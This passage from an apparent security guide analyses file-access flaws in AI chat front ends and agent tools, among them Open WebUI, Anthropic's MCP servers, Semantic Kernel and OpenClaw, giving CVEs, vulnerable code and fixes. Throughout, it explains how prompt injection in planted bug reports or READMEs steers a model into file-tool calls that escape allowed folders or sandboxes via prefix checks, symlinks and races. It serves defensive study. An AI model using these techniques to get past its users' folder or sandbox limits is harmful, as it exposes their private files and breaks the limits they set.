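The last line was safe because the library behind `sendFile` blocked any file outside `directory` and returned status 403, "forbidden". But the second line had already checked whether the file existed, and a missing file produced status 404, "not found". Anyone who could reach the server, even without logging in, could use the two status codes to learn whether a file existed anywhere the process could check.

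An attacker could use this flaw (CVE-2026-34523) to find out which programs are installed or guess the machine's usernames, and then plan another attack. Version 1.17.0 fixes it.

The request contained an encoded form of `../`, which the first line decoded. A filter that searched the URL for `..` before decoding would have found nothing. Any check on a path has to run after the last decoding step and before the first disk operation, even if that operation only tests whether a file exists.

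### Three features with the same mistake in ChuanhuChatGPT

ChuanhuChatGPT is a web interface for ChatGPT and other models. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-5982* (2024) lists three functions that passed unsanitised user input to Python's `os.path.join`:

- `load_chat_history`, which loads saved conversations, let an attacker upload files to arbitrary places, potentially leading to code running on the server.
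- `get_history_names`, which lists those conversations, let an attacker create directories.
- `load_template`, which loads prompt templates, exposed the first column of CSV files, a common format for tables.

All three functions have names that suggest they only read, but two of them could change the disk's contents. A reviewer who searched only the upload and delete features would have missed them. For instance, code that lists a user's chats may create that user's folder if it doesn't exist, in a location determined by a path from the request.

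The template flaw exposed only part of a file, but even the first column of an exported customer list might contain names or email addresses.

Exploit Intel lists 20240918 as the first version without the flaw, although the published description places the flaw in "the latest version", which could suggest that no fix exists. The version number is a date in September 2024. *CVE-2024-5982* (2024), the record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives a later date, 29 October, for the flaw's publication.

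### When the path is right but the file belongs to someone else

In early versions of Open WebUI, any logged-in user could list, read and delete every file that anyone had uploaded (CVE-2026-45301). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2753* (2026) republishes the report by Yuval Gal, who tested a clean installation with an administrator account and an ordinary one. Gal uploaded two files as the administrator, then used the ordinary account to list both, read one and delete the other. The server checked that the user was logged in but not that the user owned the file. Version 0.3.16 fixes this.

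The file that Gal read was stored where it belonged, in `/app/backend/data/uploads`, under a name made of a random identifier and `test.txt`. A containment check would have correctly passed, because the administrator's own downloads used the same path.

A containment check takes only a path and a folder, so it returns the same result for a file's owner and a stranger. An ownership check needs the user, the file's record and the requested action, since a person may have permission to read a file but not to delete it. The Common Weakness Enumeration lists the missing ownership check separately from path traversal, as CWE-639, authorisation bypass through a user-controlled key, where the key is the identifier in the request.

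If each user has a separate folder, a containment check can also keep users out of each other's files, provided the server identifies the user from the login session and confines every request to that user's folder. This arrangement stops working once users can share files, which most chat front ends for teams allow.

### Sharing a chat made its files deletable

Sharing is what went wrong in a later Open WebUI flaw (CVE-2026-45671). By then the project had a function, `has_access_to_file`, that decided whether a user could perform an action on a file. OSV's *GHSA-26g9-27vm-x3q8* (2026) shows the faulty branch, which amounts to this:

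```python
if Chats.get_shared_chats_by_file_id(file_id):   # anybody's shared chat
    return True                                  # for any kind of request
```

The function approved any request for a file that was in a shared chat on the server. It didn't check whether the user had access to that chat or whether the request was to read the file or delete it. If Anna attached a report to a chat and shared the chat with one colleague, every account on the server could delete the report. Open WebUI had no way to recover it and kept no record of who had deleted it. If the report was also in a knowledge base, a collection of documents that the model searches, it disappeared from there without notice to users.

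An attacker needed the file's identifier, which is random and impractical to guess. But Open WebUI gave the identifiers of all files in a knowledge base to anyone who could read that knowledge base. Teams commonly share knowledge bases, so an ordinary colleague could get the identifiers. Random identifiers make an attack harder, but the server still needs to check who owns the file.

The reporter suggested applying the branch only to read requests. That would have stopped the deletions, but every user could still have read the file. Open WebUI instead redesigned sharing in version 0.9.0 so that the branch gave access only to users with permission to see the shared chat. According to the OSV entry, versions 0.9.0 and later are not affected.

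According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2763* (2026), the new code checked for permission to read the chat even when the request was to delete the file. Anna's colleague could therefore still delete her report with read-only access to the chat.

In version 0.9.5, an attacker could also get the function to approve access to another user's file. When a user sent a message, the browser supplied the identifiers of the attachments, and the server recorded them without checking whether the user had access to those files. An attacker could list Anna's file as an attachment in their own chat and then share that chat with themselves. The function approved the request because the file was now in a shared chat that the attacker could read.

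The report includes a test of Open WebUI's own functions with a simulated database. The access function denied the attacker access before the false attachment and granted it afterwards. Version 0.9.6 fixes both problems (CVE-2026-54010) by letting users attach only files that they own or can read, and by no longer treating read permission as permission to delete. An access check that relies on stored records can wrongly grant access if those records are false, so the code that writes them needs a check too.

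### Ownership flaws in other front ends

*Chainlit vulnerable to improper access restriction* (2026), a notice from Japan's vulnerability database JVN, reports that Chainlit had another flaw besides its path flaw: a logged-in attacker could view chat threads or take ownership of them (CVE-2025-68492). Version 2.8.5 fixes this but still has the file-read flaw fixed in 2.9.4.

NVD's *CVE-2026-23522* records that LobeChat's database query for removing files from a knowledge base did not check ownership, because the filter on the user's identifier was commented out. A logged-in user who knew the identifiers of a knowledge base and a file could delete someone else's file. GCVE's *CVE-2026-23522* (2026) notes that both identifiers are random and hard to enumerate, which limits the practical risk. Version 2.0.0-next.193 fixes the flaw.

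LibreChat, another front end, lets users build agents, which are assistants with their own instructions and files. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-54027*, the project had added a permission check to its general file upload but not to its image upload. A logged-in user could therefore use the image upload to add files to any agent, even without permission to edit it. Because an agent may read its files while answering other people, a planted file could carry a prompt injection into their chats. Version 0.8.4-rc1 fixes the flaw.

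## File tools that take their path from the model

A planted document can distort a model's answers. If the model also has file tools, it supplies the paths they use, so an attacker may be able to choose a path through prompt injection, without an account on the machine. To exploit most of the upload and download flaws described so far, an attacker had to send a request to the server, usually from a logged-in account.

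Suppose Anna asks a coding assistant to summarise the new bug reports for her project. Anyone can file a report, and a stranger has filed one with an instruction to open a file in another folder first. If the model follows this instruction, it calls `read_file` with the path the stranger chose. Anna's account has permission to open that file, so unless she refuses the call, only the file tool can block it.

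The security firm Cyata found flaws in an MCP server for Git that attackers could exploit this way. Its researcher Yarden Porat said an attacker could put the text in a malicious README, a poisoned issue description or a compromised web page (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes the model as changing from a passive text processor into a component that acts on possibly untrusted context. It describes this component as having shell-level privileges, roughly the power to run any command the user could. A file tool gives the model much less power, because the model can only use the operations that the tool's developer wrote, and only inside an allowed folder if the tool enforces one.

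### Whether a file tool should trust the model

A developer who leaves out the path check assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the model will only request suitable files. Writing for the security company Endor Labs, Kennedy (2026) argues in *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* that this assumption is wrong. A language model can't reliably tell its operator's instructions from those in a document it is processing, so every web page, email and tool result it reads is a possible route for an attacker. Someone who can manipulate the model's input can manipulate its output, including the arguments of a tool call.

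Kennedy therefore recommends treating those arguments as untrusted input. For a path, this means the code must resolve it to its canonical form and compare it with the configured boundary; documenting the boundary isn't enough. Endor Labs found file operations prone to path traversal in 82% of 2,614 MCP implementations, though using such an operation doesn't mean the code has a flaw.

Microsoft (2026) came to the same conclusion after its researchers found flaws in the company's own agent framework, and it advises developers to treat any parameter that the model can influence as if an attacker controlled it. *MCP Security Considerations* (2026) would make this a requirement for all MCP servers, but it is an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, and not a standard. The draft goes too far in stating that the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements,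 because the specification requires servers to validate tool inputs.

Others think a local tool has no boundary to cross. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and introduced MCP, took this position in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. It described the MCP integration in its desktop program as a local development tool that operates in the user's own environment. Users choose which servers to run, and those servers can access whatever the users' permissions allow. On this view, a tool that opens Anna's file for her assistant does only what Anna could do herself.

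The security policy of the Model Context Protocol project is based on similar reasoning. A client starts a local server as a subprocess, often with the client's privileges. A malicious server is already running code on the machine, so the project's libraries don't try to protect the client from it.

This is reasonable for a tool whose file access nobody has restricted. If Anna installs an assistant that may open any file she can open, there is no allowed folder for a path to escape. A prompt injection can still do damage, but a containment check won't help. Anna would have to give the assistant less access.

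The reasoning fails once there is an allowed folder. Anna chose that folder to keep the model away from her other files, so a path outside it breaks her limit even though her account could open the file. Her account's permissions also don't show whether the path came from her or from the stranger who filed the bug report, who has no right to read anything on her disk.

Projects that share Anthropic's view partly accept this. Under OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the project takes no action on reports that consist only of a prompt injection, unless the injection gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. The MCP project likewise accepts reports of sandbox escapes, even for local servers. A file tool that opens a path outside its configured folder seems to meet both conditions. OpenClaw also advises operators to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model and to limit the damage in advance,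 which is close to Kennedy's position. The remaining dispute is over who is responsible when a user grants broad access and an attacker misuses it through prompt injection.

A path check restricts where a tool acts, but it can't determine whether the user wanted the action. If the bug report contains an instruction to delete `notes.txt` inside the allowed folder and the model follows it, the path passes even a perfect containment check. Protecting that file requires another safeguard, such as a read-only tool, a confirmation before each deletion or a backup.

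### How a folder with a longer name passed the check

Anthropic's filesystem MCP server lets a model read, write and list files. The user names one or more allowed directories when setting it up. Until July 2025, the server also accepted paths in neighbouring folders whose names began with the name of an allowed folder (CVE-2025-53110). Beber, in *EscapeRoute*, traces the flaw to a comparison that works like this:

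```javascript
// simplified
const ok = allowedDirectories.some(dir => requested.startsWith(dir));
if (!ok) throw new Error("Access denied");
```

`startsWith` is a general function for strings. It compares characters from the left and returns true if the requested path begins with all the characters of the folder's path. It takes no account of where a folder's name ends. Suppose the allowed folder is `/home/anna/project`:

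| Requested path | Begins with `/home/anna/project`? | Components | Inside the folder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/anna/project/notes.txt` | yes | `home`, `anna`, `project`, `notes.txt` | yes |
| `/home/anna/project-keys/notes.txt` | yes | `home`, `anna`, `project-keys`, `notes.txt` | no |

Both paths begin with the same 18 characters, so both pass. The next character is a slash that ends the folder's name in one path and a hyphen that continues it in the other.

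Comparing whole components works because the operating system looks up each component as a unit, so `project` and `project-keys` are different names. The allowed folder has three components, and a canonical path is inside it only if its first three components match the folder's. A path with `project-keys` as its third component is therefore outside the folder.

A program can get the same result with strings by adding a separator to the end of the folder's path before comparing. For example, `/home/anna/project-keys/notes.txt` does not begin with `/home/anna/project/`. The program must then handle the folder itself separately, because its path has no trailing slash. It must also avoid adding a second slash if the configured path already ends in one.

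Resolving the path first doesn't correct the error, because the canonical path of a file in `project-keys` still begins with `/home/anna/project`. The filesystem server did resolve links, and then used `startsWith` on the result. (A separate flaw in its handling of links, CVE-2025-53109, opened up the rest of the disk.)

The prefix error exposes only neighbouring files and folders whose names begin with the allowed folder's name, but such names are common. People copy `project` to `project-backup` before a risky change, and a file called `project.zip` beside the original would also be exposed. Numbered folders are worse, because a server limited to `/data/customer1` would also accept everything in `customer10` to `customer19`. If no matching folder exists, an attacker may be able to make the server create one, but it would be empty and mainly useful in combination with another flaw.

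Beber typed the requests into Claude directly, so the demonstration shows a flaw in the server, not a successful prompt injection. Claude first reported the allowed directory, `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, and then listed a sibling called `allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`. In another test, Claude rechecked the list of allowed directories after accessing a folder that wasn't on it, and flagged this as a possible security vulnerability. The warning came too late to prevent the access, so the server still needs a check that refuses such paths.

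GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) lists two series of affected versions, one numbered up to 0.6.2 and one numbered by date, and gives 2025.7.1 as the version that fixes the flaw for both.

A tester can check a file tool for this error by creating a sibling folder whose name is the allowed folder's name plus extra characters, putting a harmless file in it and requesting that file through the tool. Requests for a folder with an unrelated name won't reveal the error, because `startsWith` rejects those correctly.

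### The same comparison in other Anthropic software

A month after the filesystem server's fix, an advisory described the same error in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (CVE-2025-54794). Claude Code was supposed to stay within the directory where the user started it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), an attacker needed a directory whose name began the same way, or the ability to create one, and a way to get untrusted content into the model's context. Version 0.2.111 fixed the flaw, and most users received it through automatic updates.

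In April 2026 the error appeared again, in a library for building TypeScript applications on Claude (CVE-2026-34451). The library includes a memory tool, which stores the model's notes as files in a local folder. According to GitHub's *GHSA-5474-4w2j-mq4c* (2026), the folder's path lacked a separator at the end, so a model steered by prompt injection could supply a path that let it read and write in sibling folders. If an application kept each customer's memory in a numbered folder, the model could have reached other customers' memories. The flaw affected versions from 0.79.0 until 0.81.0 fixed it.

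The same company published the same error in three programs within nine months. The comparison looks correct in review, and it passes any test that uses one path inside the folder and one path somewhere else entirely. Searching the source code for `startsWith`, or `startswith` in Python, near file operations is a quick way to find other copies of the error.

### A repository limit that the server never applied

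The MCP server for Git, mcp-server-git, had no comparison at all. Git keeps the history of a set of files in a repository, and the server lets a model view that history and make changes. A user can start the server with a `--repository` option that names the repository the model may use. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* shows that the server never compared a tool call with this option. The important lines were these, with comments added:

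```python
repo_path = Path(arguments["repo_path"])   # written by the model
repo = git.Repo(repo_path)                 # opens that repository
```

The server opened any repository whose path the model supplied, even outside the configured limit, as long as the server process had permission to access it (CVE-2025-68145). Ordinary use would not reveal the flaw, because the model normally supplies the path of the project the user is working on, which is within the limit.

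The `git_init` tool, which creates a new repository, also accepted any location (CVE-2025-68143). The other tools work only on existing repositories, which would have kept them out of most private folders, but an attacker could use `git_init` to turn such a folder into a repository first. According to Cyata, the attacker could then get private files read into the model's context, although the flaws alone did not send the contents to the attacker. With a second tool that could write files, the attacker could also run code.

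Cyata found a third flaw in `git_diff`, which compares versions of files. The server passed the `target` argument straight to Git, which could interpret it as a command-line option and overwrite a file (CVE-2025-68144). A reviewer who checked only arguments with "path" in their names would have missed this flaw.

Anthropic accepted the missing limit as a vulnerability only after a second report. Cyata first reported it on 24 June 2025, together with the `git_init` problem. A day later the report had the status "informative", which generally means that no fix is planned. Cyata sent the second report in July with the `git_diff` flaw and a way to run code, and Anthropic reopened the case that month. It accepted the report in September, and the three CVE numbers followed in December. The first report had already described more than a prompt injection on its own, because the tool ignored a limit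 the user had set.

Version 2025.12.18 fixes the repository limit. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the server now resolves both the configured repository and the requested path, following symbolic links, then checks that the requested path is inside the repository. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* lists the `git_init` fix under an earlier version, 2025.9.25.

GitLab's list also includes a later flaw in the `git_add` tool, which takes a list of files as well as a repository. The server didn't check that those files were inside the repository, relying instead on a library function that didn't enforce this for relative paths. A relative path containing `..` could therefore add an outside file to Git's staging area, and a later operation might expose it. Version 2026.1.14 fixes the flaw, which is still present in the December release.

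A tester should therefore start the server with a path limit and try every tool argument that can determine a path, using harmless files outside the limit. The server may restrict `repo_path` correctly but not the list of files in the same call.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes the project's reference servers as educational examples that are not ready for production, and excludes their repository from vulnerability reporting. But people also run these servers as they are, and Kennedy points out that developers are meant to copy their patterns. If a company based its own server on an old copy of mcp-server-git, that server may still have the flaw, and a scanner that looks only for the original package and version number would not find it.

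### A helper function that the model could call by mistake

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. Its `SessionsPythonPlugin` lets an agent run Python code in a cloud sandbox with its own file system. The agent process runs on a separate host machine, and the sandboxed code can't access that machine's disk. Helper functions on the host move files in and out of the sandbox.

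In the .NET version, the download helper, `DownloadFileAsync`, was accidentally labeled `[KernelFunction]`, according to Microsoft. This label adds a function to the tools the model can call and gives the model a description of the function's parameters. The helper saved the file on the host at the path given in one of these parameters, `localFilePath`, without checking it (CVE-2026-25592).

The model could therefore copy a file from the sandbox to anywhere on the host that the agent process could write. Since the model could also create files in the sandbox, an attacker whose prompt injection succeeded could choose both the file's contents and its destination. Microsoft's researchers showed that an attacker could use this to run code on the host the next time a user signed in.

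The sandbox did keep the Python code off the host's disk, but the helper ran on the host with the agent's permissions because it had to write files there. Any function that moves data across a sandbox boundary needs its own path check on the side the sandbox is meant to protect.

The upload helper, in both the .NET and Python versions, accepted any path on the host, so a prompt injection could make it copy a private file, such as an SSH key, into the sandbox.

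Microsoft removed the label, so the model can no longer call the download helper. A developer's own code still can, so Microsoft added a check that resolves the path to its canonical form and compares it with a list of permitted directories. Uploads have similar protection, but developers have to switch it on.

Removing the tool was the more dependable change because it doesn't rely on comparing paths correctly. The model didn't need to choose a location on the host. When a model only needs to read a file's contents or hand over a result, the application can choose the location, as a server does when it stores an upload under a name it generated.

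Microsoft's GitHub advisory, *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026), gives 1.71.0 as the fixed .NET version. Its text mentions only .NET, but its list of affected packages also includes the Python package before version 1.39.3. A Python team that read only the title could conclude that the flaw did not affect its agents. Version 1.39.4 is a safer minimum for Python teams because it also fixes a separate flaw that let a prompt injection run code through a search filter (CVE-2026-26030).

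For developers who can't upgrade, the advisory suggests a function invocation filter, which is code that checks each tool call before it runs. The filter should reject any `localFilePath` that is not on a list of allowed locations. If that list contains folders, the filter has to compare whole path components, or it will have the same flaw as the filesystem server.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which recorded no exploitation as of 9 February 2026. That was three days after the advisory appeared, so the assessment provides little evidence about later attacks.

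A developer can catch this kind of mistake by printing the list of tools the application offers the model and comparing it with the intended list. In Semantic Kernel, a single unexpected entry with a parameter called `localFilePath` would have revealed the flaw.

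## Links, and checks that fail open

A file tool can compare whole path components correctly and still open a file outside the allowed folder, because the comparison checks only the text of the path, and any component could be a symbolic link that leads outside the folder.

Suppose Anna's allowed folder, `/home/anna/project`, contains a symbolic link called `guide.md` that points to `/home/anna/private/guide.md`. The path `/home/anna/project/guide.md` passes the comparison, but a tool that opens it gets the private file.

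A stranger can plant such a link in a Git repository or a TAR archive. The link holds only its target's path, so the stranger only has to guess where the private file is. That is often easy, since many programs keep their keys and settings in the same place on every machine. The link can also come from another account with write access to the folder, or from an agent that runs commands there.

People use links for good reasons, such as sharing one file between two parts of a project, so many tools check where a link leads and refuse it only if the target is outside the allowed folder. This check is easy to get wrong, especially in the code that handles errors.

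### How the filesystem server discarded its own refusal

Anthropic's filesystem MCP server, whose prefix comparison also let through neighbouring folders, did resolve links, and it rejected those that led outside. Its error handler then discarded the rejection (CVE-2025-53109). Beber prints the validation function. In this shortened version, `isAllowed` stands for the prefix comparison, and the numbers mark the lines that matter:

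```javascript
const absolute = path.resolve(requestedPath);
if (!isAllowed(absolute)) throw new Error("Access denied");        // 1
try {
  const realPath = await fs.realpath(absolute);                    // 2
  if (!isAllowed(realPath)) throw new Error("Access denied");      // 3
  return realPath;                                                 // 4
} catch (error) {                      // meant for files that don't exist yet
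  const parent = path.dirname(absolute);
  try {
    const realParent = await fs.realpath(parent);
    if (!isAllowed(realParent)) throw new Error("Access denied");  // 5
    return absolute;                                               // 6
  } catch {
    throw new Error("Parent directory does not exist");            // 7
  }
}
```

Line 1 checks the text of the path. It comes before the first `try`, so a refusal there is final.

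Line 2 follows all links and produces the canonical path. For an ordinary file inside the folder, that path passes the check on line 3, and line 4 returns it.

If the file doesn't exist, `realpath` raises an error at line 2 and the program jumps to the `catch` block. The developers expected this, because a tool that writes files must be able to create new ones. The block resolves the parent folder instead, and if that is inside the allowed folder, line 6 returns the path unchanged.

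For a link to an existing file outside the folder, line 3 correctly raises "Access denied". But line 3 is inside the `try` block, so the error goes to the `catch` block. The `catch` block doesn't check the error type, so it treats the refusal like a missing file. It checks the parent of `absolute`, which is the folder that contains the link, and that folder is allowed. Line 6 then returns the path with the link still in it. The calling function opens that path, and the operating system follows the link to the file that line 3 rejected.

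The outcome depends on where the link is in the path. In these examples the allowed folder is `/home/anna/project`, and every link leads outside it:

| Requested name | Numbered lines that run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt`, an ordinary file | 1, 2, 3, 4 | correct path |
| `new.txt`, which doesn't exist | 1, 2, 5, 6 | correct path |
| `guide.md`, a link to an existing file | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | the tool opens the outside file |
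| `draft.md`, a link to a missing file | 1, 2, 5, 6 | a write creates the outside file |
| `logo.txt` inside `shared`, a link to a folder | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | refused, with the wrong message |

In the last row, the parent of `logo.txt` is `shared`, which resolves to a folder outside, so line 5 raises an error. The inner `catch` block discards this error too, but raises its own, so the request still fails. The user gets a misleading message about a missing directory, and the file stays private. A tester who tried only a file in a linked folder would therefore have concluded that the server handled links properly.

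In Beber's demonstration, an account with few rights created the link, and Claude ran on behalf of a privileged user on the same computer. The server returned the contents of a system file that controls who may act as the superuser. Beber then used a link to write a file that macOS runs at login, and Calculator opened the next time the user logged in. Beber placed the link in a neighbouring folder that the prefix error had made accessible, but an attacker who could write to the allowed folder could have placed it there instead, so correcting the prefix comparison alone would not have fixed this flaw.

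Version 2025.7.1 fixes both flaws. For the older numbering series, Beber gives 0.6.3 as the first fixed version, while OSV's *Model Context Protocol Servers Vulnerable to Path Validation Bypass* (2025) gives 0.6.4, so 2025.7.1 or later is the safer choice.

A tool that searches a whole folder tree must run the check on every file and folder it reaches, because any of them may be a link. Eve (2026), an automated security researcher that posts to the oss-security mailing list, found that the repaired filesystem server resolves each entry and compares the result with the allowed directories as it moves down the tree.

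### A check that cannot finish must refuse

A check fails open if it allows the action when an error occurs inside it, and fails closed if it refuses it. The filesystem server's outer `catch` block failed open and its inner one failed closed, although both discarded a refusal in the same way.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also failed open before version 3.0. When it could not resolve a path, it fell back to the original path and wrote there without asking the user.

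Developers write such fallbacks because the first version of a check often refuses all new files, which `realpath` can't resolve, and users complain that the tool can't save anything. A fallback stops the complaints, and the tests pass because a typical test suite only saves a new file, reads an existing one and requests something plainly outside the folder.

But a path can fail to resolve for other reasons. The process may lack permission to search one of the directories, or two links may point at each other. The path's destination is then unknown, so the program has no basis for allowing it. The fallback should run only when the error specifically reports a missing file, and any other error should end the request. The error handler also shouldn't catch the exception that the check raises when it refuses a path. One way to prevent this is to put only the call to `realpath` inside the `try`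 block and do the comparison after it.

This would have corrected the third row of the table but not the fourth, because `realpath` reports a missing file both for a link whose target is missing and for an ordinary new name.

### Files that do not exist yet

A dangling link is a link whose target is missing. Most functions that test whether a file exists follow the link and report that nothing is there. If `draft.md` is a dangling link inside the project, a program that relies on such a function treats the name as unused. When the program then writes to `draft.md`, the operating system follows the link and creates the target, even if it is outside the project.

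Checking the parent folder of the requested path doesn't catch this. That folder, `/home/anna/project`, is allowed, but if the link points to `/home/anna/private/draft.md`, the new file will end up in `/home/anna/private`, which is not allowed. To find that second folder, the program has to read the link. Python's `realpath` does so in its default mode and returns the path of the missing target. The Node.js function in the filesystem server raises an error instead, so a JavaScript developer has to write the code that reads the link.

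OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, had this flaw in an optional setting that keeps its file tools inside a folder called the workspace. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026), if a link in the workspace pointed to a missing file outside it, the first write could pass the check and create that file. Once the file existed, the check could resolve the link correctly and reject later writes, so a tester who used an existing target would have seen only refusals.

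A second GitHub advisory describes a closely related flaw in `apply_patch`, a tool that makes a set of edits to files. The repaired code follows a link's target up to the nearest existing folder, resolves that folder, and blocks the write if the result is outside the workspace. Version 2026.2.26 contains both fixes.

### The gap between check and use

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the program acts on it. Most file operations take a name, and the operating system looks up the name again for each one. If someone changes what the name refers to between the check and the operation, the program acts on a file it never checked.

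Suppose Anna's assistant is about to read `notes.txt`, and an attacker controls another program that can write to the same folder:

| Moment | File tool | Attacker's program | What `notes.txt` is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | resolves `notes.txt` | | an ordinary file |
| 2 | confirms that it is inside the folder | | an ordinary file |
| 3 | | replaces it with a link to a private file | a link leading outside |
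| 4 | opens `notes.txt` by name | | a link leading outside |
| 5 | returns the private file's contents | | a link leading outside |

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race, and the weakness catalogue lists it as CWE-367. It long predates language models. In *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution*, Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues say it occurs between two system calls that involve a file's name, one that checks the file and one that uses it.

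The gap remains even if the program opens the canonical path instead of the requested one. The canonical path contained no links when the program resolved it, but somebody can replace any part of it with a link before the program opens it. Neil (2025) shows this in *Traversal-resistant file APIs* with a short Go program that resolves all links, checks the result and opens the resolved path. Neil also describes a variant without links, in which somebody moves a directory while the system is still following a path through it. A later `..` in the path then leads to the parent of the directory's new location.

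An attacker can exploit the gap only by changing the file system at the right moment. Someone who can only send upload requests usually can't do that, and Neil thinks checking the path beforehand may be enough for a program that faces only such attackers. An agent is often more exposed. If the model can run commands, a successful prompt injection can start a program that keeps swapping a file for a link and back while the file tool works in the same folder. The gap may be very short, but the program can try thousands of times.

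OpenClaw had several such races. In one, an attacker could redirect a link between the check and the write in a function called `writeFileWithinRoot`, as GitLab's *OpenClaw's TOCTOU symlink race in writeFileWithinRoot* (2026) records. The function did check the location again before it finished, but by then it had already created or emptied a file outside the folder. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25136 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) describes the new order of events in version 2026.3.1:

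1. If the file exists, the function opens it without emptying it.
2. If the file is missing, the function creates it in a mode that fails when anything already has that name.
3. It checks which file it has opened and whether that file is inside the folder.
4. Only then does it empty the file and write the new contents.
5. If it detects a race, it removes any file that it created outside.

The check now applies to the opened file, which stays the same file even if somebody renames it or puts a link in its place. *Potential file system race condition*, a rule description from the code-scanning tool CodeQL, also recommends working with open files instead of file names where possible.

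Steps 2 and 5 show why new files are harder here too. A program can open an existing file and harmlessly close it if it is the wrong one. But it has to create a missing file to open it, so if a folder in the path has become a link, the new file is already in the wrong place when the check runs. The creation mode in step 2 fails if a link, even a dangling one, already has the file's name, but it still follows links in the folders above.

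The filesystem MCP server had a similar race when it wrote or edited files. According to an analysis of the patch by Miggo, a security company, the repaired server creates new files in the same exclusive mode. To change an existing file, it writes to a temporary file and then renames that over the old one. Renaming replaces a link instead of following it, so the link's target stays unchanged.

### Hard links

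On Linux and macOS, a directory entry connects a name to a file's contents. One file can have several of these entries, called hard links, possibly in different folders. None of the names is the original, and a change made through one appears under all the others.

A program can resolve a symbolic link by reading the path it contains, but a hard link contains no path. If `/home/anna/project/notes.txt` and `/home/anna/private/notes.txt` are hard links to one file, the canonical path of the first is still `/home/anna/project/notes.txt`. A containment check correctly accepts this path because it is inside the project folder, but the tool still reads and changes the private file.

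Hard links are harder for an attacker to plant. Both names must be on the same file system, ordinary users can't normally make hard links to directories, and many Linux systems stop users from linking to files they don't own unless they can both read and write them. Git doesn't store hard links, so cloning a stranger's repository won't create one. But a TAR archive can contain them, and so can a folder where an agent has run commands.

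The operating system counts each file's names, or hard links, and a tool can refuse files with more than one. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) explains that OpenClaw could follow hard links to files outside the workspace, mainly in installations whose operators had turned on the workspace restriction, which is off by default. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25512 · Npm · Openclaw* reports that the restricted tools have rejected files with more than one hard link since version 2026.2.25. The count doesn't show where the other names are, so this rule also rejects harmless files, such as libraries that some package managers hard-link to save disk space.

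### How OpenClaw repaired two functions and missed two others

OpenClaw keeps a few text files about each agent in that agent's workspace. `AGENTS.md` holds instructions, for example, and `IDENTITY.md` holds the agent's name, emoji and picture. People can read and change these files through the gateway, OpenClaw's server process.

Two OpenClaw gateway functions, `agents.files.get` and `agents.files.set`, accepted only file names from a fixed list. This stopped requesters from using `..` or an absolute path, but if a listed file such as `AGENTS.md` was a symbolic link, the gateway opened whatever the link pointed to. GitHub's *OpenClaw gateway agents.files symlink escape allowed out-of-workspace file read/write* (2026), the project's own advisory, describes the result as arbitrary file read and write with the gateway's permissions (CVE-2026-32013).

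Version 2026.2.25 fixed both functions. They now resolve the workspace and file paths, reject links that lead outside the workspace, and still accept links that stay inside it. The developers added tests for both kinds of link.

Two other functions in the same source file, `agents.create` and `agents.update`, still followed links (CVE-2026-35632). They did not use the repaired code, because they didn't take a file name from anyone. They always added their text to `IDENTITY.md`, as this simplified extract from GitHub's advisory on the incomplete repair shows:

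```javascript
const identityPath = path.join(workspaceDir, "IDENTITY.md");
await fs.appendFile(identityPath, text);   // follows a link
```

No part of this path comes from the request, so a reviewer looking for user-supplied names would have missed it. An attacker who could place a link called `IDENTITY.md` in the workspace, and then have the gateway create or update the agent, could add text to a file elsewhere on the disk. That text included the agent's name and picture setting, which the requester chose and the server barely sanitized. The functions could only append, but that is enough to do damage in a configuration file that a program reads line by line.

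When the program prepared a new agent's workspace, it tried to create `IDENTITY.md` in exclusive mode, which fails if the name is taken. If a link was already there, the attempt failed with an "already exists" error. The code ignored that error, presumably because it normally means that the file is left over from earlier use, and `agents.create` went on to append. As in the filesystem server, the developers assumed a harmless cause for an error that could have several. The program could have checked what kind of entry already had that name.

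The published version numbers for this flaw conflict. GitHub's advisory, from 26 March 2026, gives 2026.2.22 as the last affected version and lists no fixed one, and VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt;= 2026.2.22* repeats that limit. The limit can't be right, because the advisory describes a gap left by the first repair, and that repair only appeared in 2026.2.25. OSV's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.24* (2026) lists 2026.3.24 as the fixed version, which fits the order of events. An operator who relied on the 2026.2.22 limit could have kept an affected version, believing it was safe.

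The same kind of omission happened again within days. The developers had already protected other operations against the race between checking a path and acting on it, but `apply_patch` was still vulnerable when it removed files or created directories. In GitHub's notice, the maintainers confirm the flaw in these two operations but say the reporter overstated its scope by including other editing functions. Snyk (2026), a security company, lists a race in attachment handling, and a GitHub advisory from May 2026 covers one in reads from a sandbox.

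| Fixed in | Operation that could follow a link out of its folder |
|---|---|
| 2026.2.25 | reading and writing agent files; hard links in restricted workspaces |
| 2026.2.26 | first write through a dangling link |
| 2026.3.1 | race in `writeFileWithinRoot`; race in reading attachments |
| 2026.3.24 | adding text to `IDENTITY.md` |
| 2026.3.31 | race in removing files and creating directories with `apply_patch` |
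| 2026.4.22 | race in reading files from a sandbox |

The version numbers are dates, so these repairs took about two months. Each advisory names particular functions, and repairing only those leaves the rest of the program unchanged. When a developer finds one function that follows links, it is worth listing every call that reads, writes, appends to, creates or deletes something in the same folder, including calls with hard-coded file names.

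## Finding these flaws

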